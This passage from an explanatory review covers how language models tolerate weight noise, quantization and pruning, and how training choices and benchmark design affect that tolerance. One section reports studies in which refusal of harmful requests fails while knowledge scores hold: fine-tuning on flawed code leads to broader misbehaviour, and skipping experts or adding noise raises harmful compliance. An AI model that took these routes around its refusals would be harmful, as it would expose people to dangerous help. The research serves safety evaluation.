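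The effect also appeared in OLMo-1B, whose developers released checkpoints (copies of the weights saved throughout training). Springer and colleagues fine-tuned several of these checkpoints to follow instructions. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens did about 3% worse on a test of instruction following and 2% worse on school science questions than the checkpoint from 2.3 trillion, although it had done better before fine-tuning. OLMo-7B showed no such reversal up to 3 trillion tokens.

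The OLMo-1B checkpoints came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so the later checkpoint differed in learning rate as well as data. Springer and colleagues avoided this problem in their small models by lowering the learning rate to zero at the end of every run.

### Formulas for rounding damage

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, found a similar trend for rounding. They trained models with 30 to 220 million weights on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, rounded them with GPTQ and fitted a formula to the damage:

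rise in loss = C × (Dᵃ / Nᵇ) × e^(−P/c)

D is the number of training tokens, N is the number of weights, and P is the number of bits per weight after rounding. The other letters are positive constants. Because a and b are similar, the damage depends mainly on D/N, the number of training tokens per weight. With enough data, further training makes the rounded model worse while improving the original.

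*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) fits a related formula to checkpoints of six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion weights:

rise in loss = 0.017 × D^0.5251 / (N^0.2261 × P^5.4967)

According to this formula, doubling the training data increases the damage by 44%, and doubling the model's size reduces it by about 15%. Going from 4 bits to 3 multiplies the damage by almost 5. If data and model size both grow tenfold, the damage stays about the same under Kumar and colleagues' formula but doubles under the Pythia one.

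The Pythia formula seems to overestimate the damage from rounding in some newer models. For 8 billion weights, 15 trillion tokens and 4 bits, it predicts a rise in loss of 0.40, which would increase perplexity by about half. Llama-3-8B was trained on that much text, and the closely related Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept almost 98% of its benchmark score after 4-bit rounding. Loss can rise without a matching drop in benchmark scores, and the rounding methods differed, but the constants fitted to Pythia probably don't apply unchanged to these newer models.

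### The learning rate

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues argue that the apparent effect of data in both formulas is an effect of the learning rate, which developers usually lower towards the end of training so that the weights can settle. The team rounded the weights of hundreds of checkpoints from six open training projects, with models of up to 32 billion weights trained on up to 15 trillion tokens, and compared the damage with the learning rate at each checkpoint.

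The two explanations are easy to tell apart in SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, because its learning rate stayed constant for about 10 trillion tokens. Rounding damage rose quickly at the start, hardly changed for trillions of tokens, and then jumped when the learning rate fell. In the OLMo 2 models, the damage grew gradually while the learning rate fell slowly, then sharply once it fell quickly.

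Researchers trained a model with 160 million weights at a constant learning rate for up to 100 billion tokens. They lowered the rate at several points, the earliest at 12 billion tokens. The resulting models suffered similar damage from rounding despite large differences in the amount of training data.

They also repeated part of Kumar and colleagues' study, which had used a cosine schedule. This schedule lowers the learning rate along a smooth curve for most of the run, and with it, rounding damage again grew with the amount of data. With a constant rate and a short final decline, the damage grew more slowly in a model with 70 million weights and did not grow in one with 160 million.

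A higher peak learning rate consistently reduced the damage from rounding. Models trained at peak rates of 0.001 and 0.003 had a similar loss before rounding, but rounding damaged the 0.003 model less, even though it moved that model's weights further. Stronger weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights during training, also helped, but less.

These differences match the curvature argument. In the model with 160 million weights, the trace of the Hessian stayed roughly level while the learning rate was constant and rose abruptly when the learning rate fell. The damage from rounding followed much the same pattern. Lowering the learning rate seems to let the weights settle into a narrower valley, where the loss is lower but rises faster on either side.

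### Data or schedule?

The learning rate better explains the sudden jumps in released models. SmolLM3 had seen over 3,000 tokens per weight before its learning rate fell, and its rounding damage had barely grown since early in training. OLMo-1B had seen only about 2,300 at the checkpoint that did better after fine-tuning.

The Pythia formula is especially open to this objection because it combines checkpoints from different points in the same runs. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* explains the damage by saying that late in training the weights hardly move between checkpoints, so rounding pushes them outside their recent range. A low learning rate would also make the weights move less.

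But the amount of data may still matter. Springer and colleagues' small models all finished at a learning rate of zero, and those trained on more data were more sensitive. Their model with 30 million weights was trained on up to about 4,300 tokens per weight, while Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues' model with 160 million was trained on at most 625. SmolLM3 was trained on more, but its developers did not try lowering the learning rate at several different points, so we can't tell from its training record whether an earlier decline would have done less damage.

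The learning-rate schedule may also explain part of Springer and colleagues' result. They used a cosine schedule, so their longer runs included more steps at low learning rates. A better test would be to train a model to several thousand tokens per weight at a constant learning rate and apply the same short decline in the rate at several points during training.

Chen and colleagues report the opposite trend, with the basin widening as pretraining progressed. They suggest that very long training could make a model more robust. The results may differ partly because Chen and colleagues marked answers right or wrong, while Springer and colleagues measured perplexity. As a model grows more confident, its margins widen, so it may keep giving the right answers under noise that raises its loss considerably. The widening could also have occurred during the early phase of pretraining in which Springer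 and colleagues' noisy copies were still improving.

Accuracy under noise can fall with further training too. Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, tracked an image classifier during ordinary training. Its accuracy without noise rose until training finished, but its accuracy with noisy weights peaked earlier and then fell. The learning rate was also falling during the run, so this result does not settle the dispute over whether the data or the learning rate schedule is responsible.

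### Averaging checkpoints

Averaging the weights from several points in a training run smooths out the random jitter of training steps, as lowering the learning rate does, but seems to leave the network in a flatter region. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues kept the learning rate of their 160-million-weight model constant and averaged its recent checkpoints. The average was worse than the models whose learning rate they had lowered before rounding, but it matched or beat them after rounding to 3 bits. Averaged checkpoints of OLMo-1B beat the final model both before and after rounding.

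Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Weight Averaging Mechanism in LLM Training for Post-Training Quantization*, explain why the best average depends on the number of bits. They treat each checkpoint as the sum of genuine progress, which would be the same in repeated runs, and a random fluctuation. Averaging cancels some of the fluctuation but also pulls the weights back towards older, less trained values. If the checkpoint that is d places behind the newest gets a share w_d of the average, then

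lag = Σ d × w_d

remaining noise = Σ w_d²

An equal average of ten checkpoints lags the newest by 4.5 checkpoints on average and keeps 10% of the fluctuation's variance. If each checkpoint's share of the average instead declines linearly from newest to oldest, the lag is 3 checkpoints and 12.7% of the variance remains.

In a small model, OPT-125M, equal shares worked better for 2-bit rounding and declining shares worked better for 4-bit rounding. According to Wang and colleagues' theory, this is because coarse rounding makes the network more sensitive to leftover noise, so removing that noise is worth losing some progress. With finer rounding, the lost progress matters more. Wang and colleagues tested the theory on models with up to 1.3 billion weights.

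### Sharpness-aware minimization

Developers can also train for tolerance directly. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) looks for weights θ that solve

minimize over θ: the highest value of L(θ + ε) for any ε of length at most ρ

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) trains a network to minimize the highest loss within a distance ρ of its weights. Suppose ρ = 0.05 and the loss around one minimum has a curvature of 100 in its steepest direction. The highest loss within that distance is then 0.125 above the loss at the minimum. Around a minimum with a curvature of 1, the difference is only 0.00125. SAM's objective is therefore lower at the flatter minimum unless the loss at the sharper one is lower by more than about 0.124.

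Finding the exact worst point would take too long, so SAM estimates it. At each training step, the algorithm

1. computes the gradient and moves the weights a distance ρ uphill along it;
2. computes the gradient again at this new point;
3. returns to the original weights and uses the second gradient to update them.

Each step needs two gradients, so it takes about twice the computation of an ordinary one. Watts and colleagues therefore tried SAM only at the end of training, when the learning rate falls. They took a version of OLMo-2-1B that had already seen 4 trillion tokens and trained it on another 50 billion, either with SAM or with AdamW, the usual training algorithm for language models. They then rounded both models to 4 bits:

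| Final training | GSM8K, 16 bits | GSM8K, 4 bits | Nine other tests, 16 bits | Nine other tests, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 44.0% | 21.6% | 43.1% | 40.8% |
| SAM | 42.5% | 35.2% | 43.0% | 41.2% |

Rounding halved the AdamW model's score on GSM8K but lowered the SAM model's by only about a sixth. On the other nine tests, scores fell by an average of 2.3 points with AdamW and 1.8 with SAM. Watts and colleagues' overall figure of 40% less damage from rounding therefore depends heavily on one mathematics benchmark.

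SAM also reduced forgetting during fine-tuning by 22% to 35% on three datasets, but it did not help on a fourth, a dataset of music. In smaller models, SAM still led to less forgetting than AdamW when Watts and colleagues compared models with the same loss before fine-tuning, so its benefit does not come only from training more slowly and stopping before the model becomes fragile.

Simpler changes to the learning-rate schedule had similar benefits. In a model with 60 million weights, 4-bit rounding did less damage when the peak learning rate was ten times the value that gave the lowest loss before rounding. Shortening the final decline in the learning rate from 20% of training to 10% also helped. Both changes made the model slightly worse before rounding, so a developer who chooses settings only by the loss before rounding will tend to pick a less tolerant model.

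### Training with noise

Another way to make a network tolerate noise is to add noise throughout its training. Chen and colleagues trained a language model with 127 million weights this way. At each step they added fresh Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01 to the weights, computed the gradient for the noisy network and applied the update to the clean weights. They compared the result with the same model trained by AdamW:

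| Training | Loss without noise | Loss with σ = 0.035 |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.05 | 7.41 |
| Noise with σ = 0.01 | 3.11 | 3.52 |

The model trained with noise had 6% higher perplexity than the ordinary model when no noise was added, but it withstood noise that ruined the ordinary one. Under noise 3.5 times as strong as in its training, its perplexity was about 34, compared with 1,650 for the ordinary model. It also forgot less during fine-tuning than models trained with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM).

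Some of this tolerance might come from larger weights, which make noise with a fixed σ relatively smaller. Watts and colleagues avoided this problem by scaling the random noise to the weights of each layer, and found that SAM still reduced the damage.

Jacobson and colleagues also removed this advantage, by scaling the noise to the largest weight in each filter (the set of weights that computes one output channel). They trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, to sort small images into 100 categories, and tested it with different amounts of noise:

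| Training | No noise | Noise 0.02 | Noise 0.05 | Noise 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.3% | 77.2% | 56.2% | 47.1% |
| With noise 0.05 | 78.7% | 77.7% | 70.4% | 56.6% |
| With noise 0.08 | 77.1% | 76.2% | 71.0% | 61.4% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.3 | 80.3% | 79.1% | 66.5% | 52.9% |

On new images, the best training noise was always stronger than the noise in the test. For a test at 0.02, training at 0.05 worked best among the noise levels tried. On the training images, matching the two levels generally worked best, so the extra noise helped the network cope with new images. Jacobson and colleagues explain this with a PAC-Bayes bound, in which a larger training noise reduces the penalty for large weights.

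SAM was better than noise training when the test noise was weak and worse when it was strong. Increasing ρ did not fix SAM's weakness under strong noise. With ρ = 0.8, accuracy fell to 72.3% even without noise, because SAM drove the weights into regions so flat that the gradients were too small for the network to learn much. This happened mostly early in training. Gradually increasing the perturbation from zero helped both methods and raised the best accuracy at noise 0.07 from 61.4% to 65.3%.

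The ranking was the same in simulations of two kinds of analog memory. With the less precise kind, accuracy was 65.6% after ordinary training and 74.3% after training with gradually increasing noise. With the more precise kind, SAM did best, at 80.8% compared with 79.3% for ordinary training. Someone planning to make altered copies therefore needs to know roughly how large the changes will be before choosing a training method.

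### AdamW and Muon

Tolerance differs even between networks trained with standard algorithms. Muon, a newer alternative to AdamW, has become popular because it reaches a lower loss with the same computation, and Kimi K2 was trained with a variant of it. Muon splits the gradient of each weight matrix into perpendicular directions and moves the same distance along each one, whereas plain gradient descent moves ten times as far in a direction where the gradient is ten times stronger.

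Li and colleagues trained models with 30 million to 600 million weights, some with Muon and some with AdamW, then fine-tuned them on four datasets. They compared how well the models learned the new material and how much of their original skill they kept. The Muon models always had lower loss before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, they were still better if their initial training had used little data, but the AdamW models were better if it had used a lot.

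AdamW overtook Muon after far fewer training tokens per weight in larger models. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned on mathematics questions, this happened at 320 tokens per weight for models with 30 million weights but at only 10 for models with 600 million. A common rule of thumb for spending a fixed training budget is about 20 tokens per weight, and developers of released models often use far more. If the trend continues, most large models would be more tolerant if trained with AdamW, but nobody has tested this at their scale.

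Li and colleagues attribute the reversal to their margin-to-spread ratio, which measures how clearly the right token outscores the wrong ones. Muon's models had the higher ratio when data was scarce, and AdamW's did when data was plentiful. The ratio also correlated strongly with tolerance to random noise in the weights.

They also studied a single matrix that learns to match pairs of random vectors, a simplified version of a model learning facts. They proved that after one training step, the ratio under gradient descent grows relative to Muon's as the number of facts per dimension increases, and is about 18% higher in the limit. Simulations with 10,000 steps showed the same trend. Because gradient descent is simpler than AdamW, the proof supports the explanation but does not fully cover the language models.

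### Model size

With the same amount of training data, larger models tolerate more noise and modification. Both rounding formulas predict this, and it is consistent with the wider basins that Chen and colleagues found in larger Qwen2.5 models. But a larger model trained on the same data also sees fewer tokens per weight, which may partly explain its greater tolerance.

Models in the same family can differ greatly in how many training tokens they had per weight. The four main OLMo 2 models trained on 4 to 6 trillion tokens each, so the smallest, with about one billion weights, had around 4,000 tokens per weight, while the largest, with 32 billion, had fewer than 200. Comparing these models therefore cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of training.

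OLMo-7B showed no loss from longer training up to 3 trillion tokens, but if tokens per weight are what matters, it may not have trained for long enough to become fragile. It had seen about 430 tokens per weight by then, compared with 2,300 for OLMo-1B at its better checkpoint. OLMo-7B would need around 16 trillion tokens to match that ratio.

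## Which abilities fail first and what benchmarks miss

How much change a network tolerates depends on its training and size, and also on which ability is tested. The same alteration can leave one skill almost intact and halve another, so a single score is a poor guide to whether the altered network still works.

### Different abilities under the same noise

In a 2026 preprint, Badkur and Dak added Gaussian noise to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scaling it separately for each weight matrix. At σ = 0.2, the model kept 82.2% of its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit. It kept only 45.1% of its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems.

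This σ is presumably a fraction of the typical weight in each matrix, because an absolute σ of 0.2 would be over 30 times the level that reduced Qwen2.5-7B's coding score to zero. If so, the mathematics result agrees with the analog-chip experiments by Feng and colleagues, in which 15% noise left the similar Llama-3-8B with 68% of its GSM8K score. Noise probably harms mathematics more because one wrong step makes the answer wrong, whereas a text can stay within a word limit even when its content has got worse.

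Refusal of harmful requests varied much more between random seeds. Its coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) was 67.6%, compared with less than 13% for the other abilities. For a score that averages 50%, those are typical deviations of about 34 points and less than 7 points. A low average inflates this ratio, so part of the difference may reflect how rarely the noisy copies refused. Still, testing one or two noisy copies is not enough to establish how safely the others will behave.

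The order in which abilities fail also depends on the model. Chen and colleagues found that, under random noise, refusals in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B lasted about as long as general knowledge, while coding failed earlier. In the Mistral model they tested, refusals failed well before general knowledge did.

### Recalled facts and information in the prompt

A model can answer a question from what it learned in training or from text in its prompt. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) designed tests to separate these two abilities. They used SparseGPT to prune four models with 13 to 33 billion weights, without retraining, and recorded how many weights they could delete before average accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value.

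| Task | Weights deleted |
|---|---|
| Trivia questions, no supporting text | 30% |
| Questions from a web collection, no supporting text | 40% |
| Trivia questions, with supporting text | 50% |
| Search-engine questions, with supporting text | 60% |
| Questions whose supporting text gives a made-up answer | 70% |
| Learning a simple classification rule from examples in the prompt | 60% |

The model cannot have memorized the made-up answers, so it has to use the prompt. Like pruned models, smaller models trained from scratch knew fewer facts than larger ones but used the prompt almost as well. This is probably because each fact needs its own storage in the weights, while one general procedure can copy any answer from the prompt.

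Rounding can reverse this order when the prompt is long. Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, tested five Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion weights. When the models wrote biographies from memory, three 4-bit methods lowered the factual score by only 1.3 to 2.1 points. When the task was finding items hidden in a 128,000-token text, the average loss reached 23% with the worst method. Mekala and colleagues suggest that small rounding errors in how the model encodes word positions may build up over a long text.

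The two results are compatible because the tasks in the pruning study had much shorter prompts. But they show that memory does not always fail before the ability to use the prompt.

Difficulty is a somewhat better guide to which abilities fail first. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* found that rounding reduced accuracy up to four times as much on AIME competition problems as on GSM8K. Soualhi (2026), in *The Multilingual Quantization Tax*, rounded small Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 models to 4 bits. Accuracy fell on questions that required several steps across languages, while recall in the softer sciences held up. Narrower margins and longer solutions could explain both results.

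The combination of model and quantization method can matter more than the task. One common 4-bit format lowered Llama-3.1-70B's score by 59 points on a multilingual test of finding information in long texts, but raised the score of Qwen2.5-72B, a model of nearly the same size, by 0.6 points.

### Rare cases and smaller languages

A network can also lose only a small part of one ability. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 image classifiers at each of several levels of pruning, deleting the weights gradually during training. They tested whether the change in accuracy on each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories differed from the change in overall accuracy. They also counted how many of 50,000 images had a different most common answer among the 30 pruned networks than among the unpruned ones.

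| Change | Overall accuracy | Categories affected | Images with a different usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | | |
| 30% pruned | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| Rounded to 16 bits | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| Rounded to 8-bit integers | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

The smallest numbers in the table are probably mostly due to chance. Testing 1,000 categories at the 5% level gives about 50 false positives even if nothing has changed, and independently trained networks disagree about difficult images. Rounding to 16 bits hardly changes a network, yet 58 categories and 2,019 images were counted as affected. Heavy pruning had much larger effects. At 70% sparsity, overall accuracy had fallen by less than two points, but more than a third of the categories had changed disproportionately.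 Losses in the harmed categories were on average much larger than gains in the others.

The affected images were hard even for unaltered networks, which classified 39.8% of them correctly, compared with 76.8% of all images. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe a sample. The participants judged that 44% of the affected images required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the others. They also judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the affected images, so some of the changed answers were not losses of skill.

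Languages other than English are a similar case, since most models see less of them in training. In *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, Thomas (2026) used GPTQ to round the weights of models with fewer than 4 billion parameters to 3 bits. Perplexity rose two to four times as much in other languages as in English.

A language's rarity alone does not predict how much performance a model loses in it after rounding. In Mekala and colleagues' tests on long texts, English scores fell 2.1 to 4.6 points under 4-bit rounding. With the most harmful format, scores fell 14 points in other widely used languages but only 8.4 in rarer ones. In Soualhi's experiments, performance collapsed completely in some rarer languages and some written in non-Latin scripts, but the languages affected depended on the model family. *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance*,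 a 2025 study of the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, found no extra loss outside English.

Whoever quantizes a model can partly control which languages it gets worse at by choosing the language of the calibration text. *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026) compared calibration texts in different languages for two models with 7 to 8 billion weights. The choice mattered more for GPTQ than for AWQ, which uses the text only to rescale the weights.

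Thomas instead repaired rounded models with small add-on weights for each language. These reversed 70% to 83% of the increase in perplexity for languages in non-Latin scripts, but recovered only 17% to 28% of the lost accuracy on a multilingual version of MMLU. A model can therefore look nearly repaired when judged by perplexity while most of its lost accuracy is still missing.

### How safety can fail while knowledge stays

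Chen and colleagues compared two directions of fine-tuning in Qwen2.5-7B to show how a model can stop refusing harmful requests while keeping its knowledge. Both training sets contained the same programming requests, paired with safe code in one set and with code that had hidden security flaws in the other. Betley and colleagues had earlier found that a model trained on the flawed code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming.

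Chen and colleagues computed the direction in which each training set pushes the model's weights, then moved the weights along it. The MMLU score stayed flat over a similarly wide range in both directions. Refusals persisted over a much shorter distance in the insecure direction than in the secure one. At some distances along the insecure direction, the model therefore still has its general knowledge but no longer refuses reliably.

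This experiment used one model and straight paths, while real training follows a curved one. It also measured only refusals, so it does more to explain how safety and knowledge can separate than to explain the wider misbehaviour that Betley and colleagues saw.

Refusal can also weaken without harmful training data, even when benchmark scores barely change. *SafeStart* (Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) tested nine mixture-of-experts models running about two thirds of their usual experts per token. This common way to save time skips part of the computation but leaves the stored weights unchanged. When the prompt discouraged refusal, three of the models answered 6.6 to 18.4 percentage points more of the harmful requests, while their MMLU scores fell by less than two points. Two other models became safer.

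Running all the experts for only the prompt and the first eight tokens of the answer removed most of the increase. The choice between refusing and complying is therefore largely made at the start of the answer. Knowledge scores average thousands of separate choices, so many small errors partly cancel. If refusals to different requests depend on the same few early choices, noise that changes those choices will affect many requests at once. That could also explain why refusals varied so much between random seeds in Badkur and Dak's experiment.

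### Answer flips

A model's benchmark score can stay nearly the same while many of its answers change. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared quantized models with their originals question by question and counted a flip whenever an answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Across six rounding schemes and seven tasks, accuracy changed by at most 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only one scheme, which rounded the weights to 8 bits with GPTQ and left the activations at 16 bits, caused almost no flips.

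Gains nearly match losses, even though a four-option question has three wrong answers and only one right one, because models usually have narrower margins on the questions they get wrong. On MMLU, the chat version of Llama-2-70B gave its top option an average lead in probability of 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. One form of 4-bit rounding therefore changed more of its wrong answers (13.2%) than its right ones (5.0%).

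Suppose a model with these rates starts at 60% accuracy. It loses 5.0% of its right answers, or 3.0 points. It also changes 13.2% of its wrong answers, or 5.3 points, and if a third of those become right, it gains 1.8 points. Accuracy falls by only 1.2 points, but 4.8% of all answers have switched between right and wrong. In practice, slightly more than a third of the changed wrong answers become right, which brings gains and losses even closer.

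Flips were more common on harder tasks. The same 4-bit method flipped 8% to 16% of answers on MMLU but 3% to 6% on PIQA, an easier test of everyday physical reasoning. Larger models usually had fewer flips. Changes from one wrong answer to another do not count as flips, and including them would raise the MMLU figures by 43%.

Perplexity can hide changes in the same way, because the altered model may predict some tokens better and others worse. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) therefore compares 802 altered copies of 19 models with their originals, token by token. The changes included random noise, rounding and pruning. Felicio gave each copy and its original the same text and counted how often their top-scoring next tokens differed.

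This share was close to the total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in all the token probabilities, averaged over the text. If the probabilities of two candidate tokens change from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.55 and 0.45, the total variation is 0.05. Across the copies, the share of changed tokens was typically 1.05 times the total variation, so an average shift of 3% of the probability changed about 3% of the top choices. The match held in most later tests but was worse on code for two models.

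For small alterations, the number of changed tokens grows roughly in proportion to the size of the alteration, because the model's top two candidates for some tokens are always nearly tied. Even alterations too small to move benchmark scores therefore change some tokens. At equal divergence from the original model, most kinds of alteration changed about as many tokens as random noise did, though the changes may matter more for some kinds than for others.

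Dutta and colleagues also looked for practical harm using MT-Bench, 80 two-part conversations that GPT-4 scored out of ten. All six rounding schemes lowered Llama-2-70B's score, from 7.43 to between 6.80 and 7.23. In one example, the original model correctly answered a question about the physics of a slowing satellite, but the 8-bit and 4-bit copies got it wrong. However, two of the schemes raised the 13-billion-weight model's score by about 0.3, so some of the smaller losses could be due to chance or inconsistent scoring by GPT-4.

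### Multiple choice can outlast writing

How a test collects answers can matter more than its subject. Badkur and Dak added very strong noise (σ = 2.0) to the attention weights of a single layer and tested the model on MMLU in two ways. The model retained 47.4% when they compared the likelihoods it assigned to the given options, but 4.4% when it had to write its answer. The marking program could find no answer in 93.1% of the written responses.

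Testing the same questions in both forms showed that the form of the test caused much of the apparent difference in how badly this noise damaged different kinds of ability.

A model can rank the options correctly while giving all of them very low probabilities, as OLMo-7B did after losing two super weights. Suppose a noisy model gives the right option a probability of 0.002 and each of the other three 0.001. Its answer counts as correct, but the remaining 0.995 is spread over other tokens, so the model would almost certainly write one of those instead.

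Guessing also raises the likelihood score. If 47.4% is a share of the original score, a model that started at 70% would now score 33%, not far above the 25% expected from chance.

### How many questions a test needs

A copy "measurably" loses skill only if the test has enough questions to distinguish a real loss from chance. Suppose the template scores 80% and a copy's true score is 79%. We want an 80% chance of detecting the drop, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. If each model answers different questions, the number each needs is about

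n = 7.85 × 2p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the accuracy and d is the drop. The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which comes from the 5% level and the 80% chance of detection. With p = 0.8 and d = 0.01, n is about 25,000.

If both models answer the same questions, the difficulty of the questions largely cancels, and only the flips add noise. With a flip rate f, the number becomes

n = 7.85 × (f − d²) / d²

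For f = 0.05, about 3,900 shared questions are enough. The table gives approximate numbers for other cases:

| Test design | To detect a drop of 1 point | To detect a drop of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions | 25,000 | 6,300 |
| Same questions, 15% flips | 11,800 | 2,900 |
| Same questions, 10% flips | 7,800 | 2,000 |
| Same questions, 5% flips | 3,900 | 970 |

Many benchmarks are much smaller. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so at a flip rate of 10%, the smallest drop a statistical test could reliably detect is about 7 points. A coding curve can therefore look flat under noise even if the model's true accuracy has fallen by several points.

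Potraghloo and colleagues used McNemar's test, which applies the same idea to flips. If an alteration has no overall effect, flips should be equally common in both directions. Suppose a copy loses 30 correct answers and gains 20 on a test of 1,000 questions. Its score drops by one percentage point, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five.

Scores can also change when nobody has altered the model. Graphics chips that process many requests together do not repeat their calculations exactly, and a tiny difference can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. When Potraghloo and colleagues reran unmodified models with the prompts in a different order, the share of harmful answers changed by up to 2.75 points. Small differences between a template and its copy therefore need to be compared with the differences between two runs of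 the template.

Failing to detect a loss also doesn't show that there is none. To show that, Potraghloo and colleagues required the 90% confidence interval for the change in score to lie entirely within three percentage points of zero. If a copy and its template get the same score on 1,000 shared questions, with a flip rate of 5%, the interval extends about 1.2 points on either side of zero. The copy would pass their test, but passing with a one-point limit would take more questions.

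## How differently the altered copies behave

Two copies with the same skill can differ in their wording, their answers (an answer flip) or their weaknesses. The refusals from Chen and colleagues' nine noisy copies differed mainly in wording. A weakness is a kind of input that makes a network fail, such as a doctored image or a prompt that stops it from refusing. A copy protects against the template's failures only if it has different weaknesses.

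A copy can differ from the template on many answers and still make mostly the same errors. Suppose each answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and 50 answers flip, 25 from right to wrong and 25 from wrong to right. The copy still misses 175 of the 200 questions the template missed, so it shares 87.5% of the template's errors. A network with the same score but independent errors would share 20%.

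### Neural thickets

In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise with σ = 0.001 to Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. They wanted to know how many noisy copies beat the original model, and whether the same copies did well on every task.

For the first question they defined the solution density, which is the probability that a noisy copy beats the template by a margin m:

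δ(m) = P[score(θ + ε) ≥ score(θ) + m]

The density is the share of noisy copies that score at least a given margin above the template. If the template scores 60% and 40 of 500 noisy copies score at least 65%, the density for a margin of five points is 8%. The density rose with model size at several margins. At a margin of zero, it rose from 0% in the smallest model to 64% in the largest on GSM8K, and from 8% to 60% on Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target.

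For the second question they ranked 500 copies on each of seven tasks in mathematics, programming, writing and chemistry. They then calculated the correlation between the rankings for every pair of tasks:

spectral discordance = 1 − average correlation

Discordance is 0 if the same copies lead on every task and 1 if the rankings are unrelated. Negative correlations can push it slightly above 1, to as much as 1.17 for seven tasks. Discordance also rose with model size. Typical copies gained on some tasks and lost on others, so Gan and Isola concluded that a large model is surrounded by a "thicket" of specialists.

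However, noise that only flips answers at random, without making any copy better or worse, would produce similar numbers. If a tenth of the answers on a 1,000-question test flip, a copy's score typically rises or falls by about one percentage point. About half the copies would then match or beat the template, and their rankings on different tasks would be unrelated, which gives a discordance of about 1. Gan and Isola also let the models pick tokens partly at random in these tests, which adds more chance variation.

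Both measures may therefore rise partly because larger models have wider basins. Chance is less likely to explain gains of five points or more, at least on a large test. Discordance also ignores how much the copies differ. Nam and Lee found that larger image classifiers produced less varied copies, which is compatible with rising discordance because rankings can become more scrambled while the gaps between copies shrink.

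An experiment with a much smaller network suggests that the variety comes from diverse training data. Gan and Isola trained the network to continue curves and then added noise. The noisy copies continued a straight line in many different ways if the network had trained on waves, lines and several other shapes, but in nearly the same way if it had trained only on lines.

### Perturb, select and vote

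Gan and Isola used the variety among copies to improve performance without any further training:

1. Make 5,000 copies of the template, each with different noise at σ = 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003.
2. Score every copy on 200 examples of the task.
3. Keep the 50 best.
4. Have all 50 answer each new question, and use the most common answer.

The method raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 10.8% to 63.6% on Countdown and from 79.8% to 86.7% on GSM8K. It mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning given the same amount of training computation, but every answer takes 50 runs of the model.

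Some of the gain came from formatting. When Qwen2.5-3B reached 86.7% on GSM8K, 19.0 points of the gain came from questions that the template had solved but answered in a form the marking program rejected, and another 12.3 points from questions the template had got wrong.

### The same gains from a frozen model

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced these gains and asked whether they required noise in all the weights. In OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, the full method raised the Countdown score from 66.6% to 90.8%. Noise in any single layer recovered much of this gain, and even noise in a single component of the first layer recovered at least 85% of it.

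They then left the weights unchanged and made each "copy" by adding a fixed list of random numbers, one for every token in the vocabulary, to the template's token scores at every step of every answer. Adding 2 to a token's score, a typical amount in the OLMo test, makes that token about seven times as likely relative to a token whose score is unchanged. These copies therefore differ only in how likely they are to use particular tokens.

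With 1,000 copies, this output bias raised the MATH-500 score from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for noise in all the weights. Increasing the number of noisy copies to 5,000 closed most of the gap. The table shows results for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct with 5,000 copies for weight noise and 1,000 for output bias, with the best 50 kept in each case.

| Task | Template | Weight noise and vote | Output bias and vote | Sampling and vote | Averaged weights |
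|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6% | 91.7% | 90.7% | 92.1% | 68.4% |
| GSM8K | 87.5% | 89.8% | 91.9% | 89.4% | 87.6% |
| MATH-500 | 63.3% | 80.7% | 81.3% | 77.7% | 62.0% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 38.0% | 48.3% | 52.5% | 49.8% | 36.5% |
| MBPP (programming) | 64.3% | 76.1% | 73.2% | 74.4% | 66.1% |
| ROCStories (ordering sentences) | 65.2% | 65.6% | 65.8% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| USPTO (chemistry) | 28.6% | 42.6% | 42.7% | 36.3% | 31.9% |

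Dufour and colleagues also ran a matched comparison of output bias and weight noise, using Gan and Isola's code and 5,000 copies for each method. Across four models and seven tasks, they found no significant difference in 22 of the 28 cases. Output bias was better in three cases and weight noise in the other three.

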